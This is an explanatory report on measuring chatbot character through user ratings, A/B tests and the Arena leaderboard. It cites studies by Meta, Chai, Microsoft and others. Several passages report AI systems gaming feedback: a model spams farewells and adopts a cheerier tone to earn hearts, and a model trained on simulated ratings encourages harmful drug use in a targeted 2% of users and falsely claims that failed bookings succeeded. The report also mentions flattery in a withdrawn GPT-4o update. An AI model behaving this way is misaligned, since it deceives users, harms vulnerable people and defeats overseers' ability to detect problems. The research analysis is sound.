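A hearted reply adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model predicted a 90% chance of a heart, and about 2.3 if it predicted only 10%. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so training moves the predictions towards what users did.

A label of 1 means that somebody liked the reply enough to tap the heart, but a 0 usually means that nobody tapped anything, so most good replies are labelled 0 in the training data. The replies also come from different conversations, whereas the annotators for Meta's social chat models compared two replies to the same conversation. The reward model may therefore partly learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. Han and colleagues tested the effect of losing the pairs, using a public dataset of paired comparisons. When they kept only one reply from each pair, a reward model's accuracy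 at picking the preferred reply fell by only about 3%. This suggests that the lack of pairs does little harm, but the test didn't cover the problem of unrated replies, because annotators had judged every reply in that dataset.

The model predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in heart rates measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

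Han and colleagues conclude that a developer could use the score to stop a release that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone would mostly measure positive tone. None of the ten models had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation shows only how the score behaves when nobody is trying to raise it. A reward model can go wrong when a chat model is trained hard to satisfy it, as the twelfth version of Meta's social chat model showed.

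### What the extra hearts cost

Finally, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned to write more like the highest-scoring one. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the starting model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline model, 0.1 for a "moderate" one and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

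Meta then assigned live users at random to the three models and recorded the hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
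| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate model and by 28% with the aggressive one. Hearts are so rare that these estimates are quite uncertain even with a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval is 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies for the moderate model and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. The true uncertainty is larger, because both intervals assume that prompts are independent and one user can heart a dozen replies. The moderate model's gain could therefore easily be close to zero.

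Han and colleagues say that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model stayed helpful and safe. Their figures support this better for the moderate model, whose helpfulness fell by 4%, than for the aggressive one, whose helpfulness fell by 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. If the helpfulness scores follow the usual formula for comparing two replies, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss. Safety violations rose by about the same amount with both models, even though one had three times the weight on hearts, and the rate of wrongful refusals barely changed.

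The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming bubblier and using more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Han and colleagues expected this, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and they considered it useful only for tone and style.

Some of the changes affected how the models treat people, which is a matter of character as well as manner. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly. The baseline's reply offers support and asks what is on the user's mind. The reply with a higher heart score adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources, but doesn't ask what is wrong.

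The reward model also gave low scores to refusals, including proper ones, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. The team tried to filter out the examples that caused this, but the filter made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract it. A safety reward can offset the low score for refusing to help with a crime, but it doesn't help the reply that mentions January, which is unwelcome but isn't a matter of safety. Han and colleagues published no measure of honesty or flattery that would show whether such replies became rarer.

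Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had also been most common in the training data. A warm tone matters to people in these conversations, but they may also need to hear something unwelcome, so it would have been useful to know what the warmer models told people about their relationships.

### More hearts without better replies

Oddly, the training made the models keep saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one as the average message. The aggressive model began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said a fond goodbye each time. In another example, the high-scoring reply to a user's opening greeting said how nice it had been to chat.

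An invented example shows how this can raise a rating without improving anything. Suppose 10% of a million replies are warm farewells, which earn hearts at a rate of 0.55%, and the rest earn them at 0.05%. The farewells earn 550 hearts and the other replies 450, for a total of 1,000. If the model doubles its farewells to 20% of replies, they earn 1,100 hearts and the rest 400, for a total of 1,500. Hearts have risen by half, but no reply is better, and 100,000 more people have received a farewell when they might have received an answer. A rise of 28%, like the one in Meta's test, would only require farewells to grow from 10% to 15.6% of replies.

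The example generously assumes that an unnecessary farewell earns as many hearts as a well-timed one. It also exaggerates how much farewells contributed at Meta. Replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points, or roughly 21,000 in a million. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Even allowing for farewells that don't use the word, most of the gain probably came from something else, most likely the cheerier tone. That should worry a developer more, because a change in tone is harder to spot than farewells or OpenAI's goblins.

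Other teams at Meta also found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Flattery is common there, which is partly why Nie and colleagues decided against training their social chat models directly on predicted thumbs-up. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later withdrew the update.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight. They also suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. Under that rule, the heart score would count for a farewell to a user who is leaving, but should not count for one to a user who has just arrived. The rule might also protect the January warning, if the helpfulness reward model gives a lower score to the reply without it.

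### Users who reward the wrong thing

Meta's experiment gave the whole public more or less the same bubbly model, but training on ratings could also produce a model that treats some people well and others badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on conversations that simulated users had rated. Their method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, which is all that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides.

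At first, harmful behaviour could earn high ratings from every simulated user. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about something like drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the drug use and claimed that the booking had succeeded.

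The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Each conversation included background on the user, which might suggest that the person was easily led or made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because both groups rate the responses they get highly. The same thing happened when the background didn't describe users as gullible, as long as it distinguished the two groups in some way.

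Such a model is hard to detect. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Its average user rating would look excellent, and the staff testers described earlier would probably have missed the problem too, since a confident engineer who asks a few hard questions would get the same good advice as the other 98% of users.

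Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

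All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. The models were small by today's standards, although a 27-billion-parameter model from another family behaved similarly. We therefore can't tell from the study how often real ratings would teach a model to do this. It does show that a developer can't rely on sensible ratings from most users to cancel out bad ratings from a few, because the model can learn to treat users differently.

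Evidence from real users is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used automated classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. An example is a chatbot confirming a user's belief in a plot against them. Users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than of rated conversations overall.

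Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written for them. Users in the second group often expressed regret in the conversation, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ratings reflected the harm when users had noticed it, but people who have adopted a false belief don't usually know that it is false.

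These conversations are rare. The most common severe form, severe distortion of a person's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them, and each thumb in this data applies to a whole conversation, so it is unclear which reply prompted it. The data also can't show what the same people would have thought of a more careful answer. Experiments that show people honest and flattering replies to the same question can test that better.

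Users may not be able to withdraw a thumbs-up they later regret. When Cooper and Zafiroglu examined ChatGPT's interface, users couldn't change a rating after sending it.

### What a thumbs-down can establish

A thumbs-down is better evidence than a heart because it usually means something went wrong for the user. The research behind this is on complaints typed into the chat. A thumbs-down is presumably similar, although it carries less information.

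*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large public collections of conversations and found that users mostly complained about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the sampled replies and were about as common before a complaint as before praise or an ordinary message.

Praise was less trustworthy. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users thanking the model for going along with things it should have refused. Some users were deliberately encouraging it to break its rules. Although people rarely complain about refusals, they do reward the model for not refusing, which agrees with Meta's finding that refusals seldom earn hearts.

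Learning from the complaints was harder than identifying them. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the bad replies using the complaints, then trained on the rewrites. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. They concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this and blame the way earlier researchers tested it. They asked models to improve replies that real users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then took the cases in which only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another language model which reply was better. It chose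 the fixed reply in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Researchers who relied on that judge would have concluded that the complaints were nearly useless.

The exact percentages are doubtful because they come from an automated check of whether a problem had been fixed, and on real conversations that check agreed only weakly with human annotators. The team also planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. On these planted errors, the check agreed closely with people, and the complaints again helped. A large model repaired 96% of the errors with a complaint and 86% without one.

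Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models 1,000 conversations that had satisfied the user and 1,000 that hadn't, and asked the models to tell which were which. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good ones but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 12% of the bad ones. This is another reason to keep collecting users' ratings, since a developer that replaced them with a language model's judgments would miss many of the faults that annoy people.

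Even a real complaint doesn't always mean that the model should change for everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 48% of the complaints they collected applied to anyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should have been vegan. When the complaint is about character, it may even be a sign that the model behaved well. If the man with the café gives the honest reply a thumbs-down, he is probably sincere, but a developer that trains on his rating will teach the model to leave January out. Somebody has to read the conversation to find out what kind of complaint it is, and because users rate so few replies, a developer can read a good sample of the rated ones.

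Reading the user's reaction doesn't help, however, if the user never knew anything was wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's tasks that a judge had marked as successes. The judge, a separate model, read only the simulated user's request and reaction. In an online shopping task, one version of the judge counted polite thanks after a failed attempt as approval, even though the user knew how the purchase had turned out. Three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five models stayed close to models trained on the true results for two weeks, then slowly declined.

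Kongsilp then tried a customer service task in which the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. The man with the café also can't tell whether the flattering reply has helped him on the night he rates it.

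## A/B tests on live users

An A/B test randomly gives users the old or the new version of a chatbot and compares how the two groups behave. It can record whether users come back the next day and how much they write, even if they never rate a reply. This is the best evidence a developer can get that a new version changed people's behaviour. But most published tests measure how much people use the chatbot, and more use doesn't necessarily mean a better character.

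### What random assignment shows

In an A/B test, chance decides which version of a chatbot each user gets. The two groups therefore start out alike in age, mood and habits, apart from accidental differences that shrink as the groups grow, and a public holiday or a rival's launch affects both. If users instead chose between an honest chatbot and a flattering one, and those who chose flattery came back more often, the flattery might have brought them back, or it might appeal to people who use chatbots a lot anyway. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that Microsoft runs thousands of such tests a year, and explains that if a test is sound, any difference between the groups must come from the change being tested.

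The test estimates an average:

average effect = average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version

If people with the new version use the chatbot on an average of 2.1 days a week and people with the old one on 2.0, the average effect is 0.1 days a week. The test can't show the effect on any one person, because nobody can repeat the same week with the other version. The same average could result if everybody came back slightly more often, or if one user in 50 came back on five more days and the rest didn't change.

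### Chai's early experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used A/B tests to make these chatbots more engaging. A small language model wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. The reward models learned from what users did. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the "retry" button, and a third whether both would happen.

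Chai gave each of the three to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The Chai reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to retain users. The retention figures have margins of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain its last place. Chai screened its reward models with tests that usually lasted twelve hours and measured conversation length. A company that relied only on those tests would have chosen the model that did worst by its own long-term standard, retention. Different measures of engagement therefore don't always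 rise together.

Chai also delayed some replies on purpose. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. If a new version is both slower and blunter, and conversations become 3% shorter, the developer can't tell from the test whether users minded the bluntness at all.

In a later Chai experiment, *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Users spent more time with it, and came back more often, than users who got OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues concluded that the blend offered better conversations. Yet a chatbot that changes models between messages hardly has a stable character. Each model could read the others' replies, so some of the manner carried over, but what a user was told could still depend on which model was picked. Lu and colleagues concede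 that retention may not match what is truly of interest, and they offer the average time each user spends as an alternative.

### How Meta measures engagement

The most detailed public record covers Meta's social chat model, which plays personas that users invent. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house, launched the product publicly in July 2024 and deployed the other eight by April 2025. For each update, it typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the existing model, then compared the two over seven days. A larger share would make the comparison more precise but expose more people to a model that might be worse.

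The first of its two main measures is engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a user is active. Let n be the number of users in a group and D the number of days, and let Y(i,d) be 1 if user i was active on day d and 0 otherwise. Then

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/D) × Σ_d Y(i,d)]

The second is engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. If Sᵢ is user i's total use over the week, then

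depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Meta gives the number of messages sent as an example of S. It reports each result as a "lift", the percentage by which the new model's figure exceeds the old one's.

In a hypothetical group of four people, one is active on all seven days and sends 80 messages, one is active on three days and sends 20, and two never open the app. Breadth is (1 + 3/7 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.36, and depth is 100/2, or 50 messages.

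If a new model puts off the person who sent 20 messages, depth rises from 50 to 80, even though nobody has sent more messages and the total has fallen. This happens because depth leaves out everyone who stayed away. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but the people who go on to use each version may differ, because the version itself affects who stays. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that measures which leave out some users are more prone to this distortion. Breadth covers everyone and would fall here from 0.36 to 0.25, so using both measures is safer than using depth alone.

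### What Meta's tests found

The table shows results for the eight deployed versions. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's, first on real users' prompts and then on prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, user prompts | Reward-model wins, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
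| V9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both measures by Nie and colleagues' own figures, although they count seven. V8's breadth fell slightly, and V12's depth fell. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) made gains on both measures that were statistically significant at the 95% level. Some gains were large. For example, V11's 18.2% rise would take an active user from 50 messages a week to about 59.

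V12, the over-optimised version described earlier, is the best argument for running such tests, because only the live test showed that people used it less. Meta then set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for that ceiling is mixed, because V14 scored 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth, and V11 had also passed 65% and done well. A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, gave V14 64.0%, which may be why Meta counts it as within the limit. V12 stands out more for the 27-percentage-point gap between its two scores than for how high either score was.

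If every gain in depth had lasted and built on the one before, active users would have used V15 about three quarters more than the model that preceded V8. The seven-day tests can't show whether that happened. Total engagement rises over the period in Meta's chart, but Nie and colleagues say that model updates don't account for the whole increase. Meta could have found out by keeping a small group of users on the old model for all nine months.

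### What Meta's annotators and users rewarded

Engagement is hard to train on directly, because nobody can tell from a week's usage figures which words in which reply to change. Meta therefore had annotators pick the more engaging of two replies, after reading the persona's description and either reading a conversation or holding one themselves. They also rewrote poor replies. The questions they answered changed over time, but always included whether the reply refused something it shouldn't have and whether it repeated a stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators gently provoked the persona to see whether it would stay in role, which a persona written as a shameless flatterer would do by flattering.

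The annotators often disagreed about what was engaging. Meta had three of them judge each pair of replies in one sample and trained reward models on the results. The models that score each reply separately picked the preferred reply about 71% of the time when all three annotators had agreed. They did so only 59% to 60% of the time when the label came from one annotator chosen at random, hardly better than an untrained model. Reward models also went out of date quickly. A model's accuracy was between 50% and 55% on live conversations that annotators held after its training, compared with 50% for guessing.

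Before the public launch, annotators preferred each new version to the last in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Small live tests of V2, V3 and V4 showed gains of 2% to 3% in engagement depth, though V4's gain could have been due to chance. The two methods pointed in the same direction, which encouraged Meta to go ahead, but they agreed only about engagement, which both were measuring.

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, including whether they would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences, but training on them directly was risky. Besides giving thumbs-ups at farewells, users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. It would therefore give a lower score to the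 honest café reply, which asks whether the man could run a stall for one summer. Thumbs-up rates also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could score the kind of conversation instead of the reply. Meta instead uses the two predictions to help rank sample replies, and the best of those become training examples.

### What happened to character while engagement rose

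Meta tracked several traits of the replies across versions, mostly by having a language model judge them. Some changes were clearly good for users. On prompts from real users, wrongful refusals fell from 48.8% of replies in V9 to 20.4% in V15, according to the appendix, although the main text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%. Replies that broke the persona's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

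Other changes are harder to interpret. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8, and the share free of preaching rose from 76.3% in V4 to 94.9% in V11. These increases could come from kinder replies with less scolding, or from more flattery and fewer warnings. The reply that calls cold soup wonderfully original is positive and doesn't preach. A judge might well mark the reply about January as less positive, and a careless judge might also mark it as preachy.

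The appendix gives no value for positive sentiment after V8 or for the non-preachy rate after V11, so both are missing for V13 and V14, the versions with the largest gains in engagement depth and breadth respectively. For V14, it lists wrongful refusals, reply length, use of lists and badly formatted blocks of text. The published figures include no measure of honesty or flattery, so readers can't tell whether the most engaging models told people more of what they wanted to hear.

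### Reasons for use to rise

Much of what changed between versions did not concern how the model treated people. In V9, Meta let users ask their persona for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In V10, the model began to add pictures unasked, and Nie and colleagues call that the main cause of a further 2.1% rise. These figures match the full gains in breadth for V9 and V10. Because V10's gain came mostly from the pictures, it is weak evidence that the model's character had become more likeable.

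A developer can separate some of these causes by changing one part of training at a time. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first had 10.6% more depth. This shows that recent prompts helped, but not which of the resulting habits people responded to, because a single change in training can make a model funnier, quicker to agree and more talkative at once.

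People may also use something more because it is confusing. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its MSN home page with one that opened the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people kept pressing the button, hoping it would work as before, then tried the next one to see whether it was broken too. The extra clicks faded within days, and Microsoft stopped the test early. In another Microsoft experiment, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views rose sharply as they reloaded it. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave people very poor results and increased the number of queries per person by over 10%.

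A chatbot that misunderstands people can get more messages in the same way. If the man has to explain three times that he means cold soup, he sends two more messages than he would have if the chatbot had understood him the first time, and depth goes up.

### A week is a short time

The fading clicks on MSN are partly a novelty effect, in which people use something more because it is new and then lose interest. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which use grows as people get used to a change. Both matter for character because users may enjoy a chummy new personality for a week but find it irritating by the second month, or may need that long to trust a blunter one.

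Chai's results suggest that the length of a test matters. The effect of all three of its reward models on retention grew over the 30 days, so a seven-day test would have understated the benefit. Nobody can say in advance whether the effect of a given character change will fade or grow.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a way to find out, which needs three groups. One keeps the old version throughout. Another gets the new version from the start, and the last switches to it halfway through. In the second half of the test, two groups have the same version at the same time of year, but one of them has had it for longer. The effect of that extra time is

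learning effect = average use by early switchers − average use by late switchers

If people who were switched to a new personality early use it less than people who have just been given it, some of its appeal was novelty. This design is awkward to run, so Microsoft's team proposes a statistical estimate that needs no third group but is more easily skewed by seasonal changes.

The man with the café signs his lease in the spring and won't know how business is in January until then. If the flattering reply costs him his savings, he will lose them long after a seven-day test has ended. Even a longer test wouldn't record the loss unless he stopped using the chatbot, because these tests measure use.

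### Averages and harmed users

Average use can rise while the product gets worse for a large group. Suppose all users use a chatbot equally at first. With a new version, 90% of them use it 2% more and the other 10% use it 10% less. The average effect is 0.9 × 2% − 0.1 × 10%, or +0.8%, so the new version wins the test.

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, came close to making this mistake with its recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that ranked an image lower if people were likely to open it and leave within a second. The overall figures for the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among "non-core" users, whose habits differed from those of core users. Half a second was a better cut-off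 for them. With a separate cut-off for each group, daily and weekly use held up in both groups during a month-long test.

Pinterest could find the problem because it already sorted users by behavior. Such a problem is harder to find when the developer doesn't know which users to look at, as with the simulated therapy chatbot described earlier, which gave harmful advice to only 2% of its users.

A version that harms a very small group may even do better in the test because of the harm. Suppose a million people get a new version, and 400,000 of them use it during the week, on three days each on average. The new version harms 1,000 people, or 0.1%. Perhaps it agrees with a lonely man that his neighbours are plotting against him, and he now talks to it seven days a week instead of five. If the other people harmed also use it about two more days each, the group adds 2,000 days of use to a total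 of 1.2 million, and breadth goes up by about 0.17%.

The smallest margin of error for breadth in Meta's tests of deployed versions was about 0.45 percentage points, so a test like Meta's wouldn't detect the change. If the harm had driven all 1,000 people away, breadth would have fallen by about 0.42%, which is also too little to detect. In the first case, though, the harm counts slightly in the new version's favour.

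Depth is more sensitive to a few heavy users. Suppose the 400,000 active users send an average of 50 messages each a week, or 20 million in all, and the harmed users go from 250 messages a week to 1,000. They add 750,000 messages, which raises depth by 3.75%, almost exactly the gain Meta reported for V10. Nothing suggests that Meta's gains came about this way. But average depth can rise by the same amount because many people enjoy themselves a little more or because a few people can't stop, and a developer would have to look at how the increase is spread across users to tell which happened.

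### What returning can show

Developers have a reasonable case for counting how often users return. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company checks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. By that reasoning, a rise in Meta's breadth measure is good for an assistant, but a rise in its depth measure could be a bad sign.

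Search companies drew a similar distinction long before. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B tests, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a company judging changes by revenue alone could end up filling its site with advertisements. Microsoft therefore weighs Bing's revenue against other measures, including sessions per user. Bad search results can make people search more in the short term, as the Bing bug did, but they also give people a reason to switch to another search engine later.

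The case is even stronger for a product meant as entertainment. Someone who keeps coming back to talk to a pirate persona on Instagram is probably enjoying it. Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement and entertainment matter most in a social chatbot, and that asking people to score replies is expensive and subjective.

Return rates are therefore good evidence against some kinds of bad character. If a new version sneers at people, lectures them or refuses half of what they ask, many will leave and the return rate will fall. Flattery is harder to detect this way because it gives people no obvious reason to leave. A user may be as likely to return to a chatbot that praised his soup as to one that warned him about it, perhaps more so. In April 2025, users in OpenAI's small A/B tests seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew for sycophancy. When Meta tested models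 trained to earn hearts, the models received more hearts and asked fewer questions.

### Measuring the trait itself

An A/B test can compare versions of a model only on what the developer measures. If the developer doesn't measure flattery, the test can't show whether a change made the model more flattering, even with millions of users. But random assignment works as well for comparing honesty as for comparing clicks, so a developer could add a measure of honesty to the same test.

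Web companies already do something similar with guardrail metrics. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of research at Microsoft, describes these as measures that don't show whether a feature has succeeded but that the company doesn't want to harm. Bing's page loading time is one example. A chatbot developer could have a second model read a sample of conversations from each group, with suitable privacy protection, and count how often the chatbot praised a plan without mentioning an obvious flaw.

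This approach can detect smaller changes than staff review can. With 200 conversations for each version, staff can't reliably tell a flattery rate of 10% from one of 15%. With 20,000 conversations from each group, all from different users, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 11% would be detectable. It would be best to sample each user's first conversation after the test begins, when the groups of users differ only by chance. Later, people who enjoy the flattery may bring the chatbot more of their plans, and the two groups' conversations would no longer be alike. However, first conversations won't show whether a model becomes more flattering over repeated conversations with the same user.

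The count's accuracy also depends on the model that does the reading. To detect the flattering café reply, the model would have to open the man's figures, find the ninety customers a day in January and judge that the chatbot should have mentioned them.

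## Public preference leaderboards

A public preference leaderboard ranks rival companies' models using votes from people who don't know which models they are judging. An A/B test compares versions of one developer's model, and outsiders see the results only if the developer publishes them. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. Its ranking is good evidence of which replies its visitors like, but much weaker evidence of a model's character, because each vote compares only two replies and visitors tend to like long, well-formatted and cheerful ones.

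### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two unnamed models' replies, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Since the visitor decides what "better" means, Arena needs no answer key and can rank models on songwriting or personal advice as easily as on mathematics.

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which is the same idea that Meta used to turn reward scores into preferences. Every model has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

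P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 10 and the 400 only set the scale. They come from Elo, the chess rating system the site used at first. If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 20 points gives A about a 53% chance, and a lead of 200 points about 76%.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains that the site uses logistic regression to find the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never paired in a vote. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, A is rated 200 points above C, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 76%. This method assumes that a single scale can represent all voters' preferences. But voters might prefer A to B for its warmth,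 B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and no set of ratings could fit all three preferences.

Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes against an equal opponent, a model's measured win rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, or about 22 rating points. It is therefore often impossible to tell which of two models a few places apart on the leaderboard users prefer.

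### Style control

By 2024 the site's operators were wondering why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They suspected that voters were rewarding presentation, so in August of that year they introduced style control. It adds four features of the replies to the regression: length, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression then estimates how much each feature sways voters and leaves that out of the model's rating:

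log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, z measures how far the two replies differ on a feature, and γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) give a z of 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. If γ for length were 1, a reply twice as long as the other would win 58% of votes between otherwise equal models.

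Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. The adjustment seems to have been standard for ordinary chat by August 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists an exception for the search leaderboard that month.

Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A reply that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better. If it is better, style control takes away credit the model deserved.

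The four features don't include warmth. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emoji and tone, using one of Google's Gemini models to sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. On average, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about the same win rate as a 100-point lead gives. Cheerful replies may also have been better in other ways, so tone may not explain the whole advantage. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat them narrowly, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting together, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

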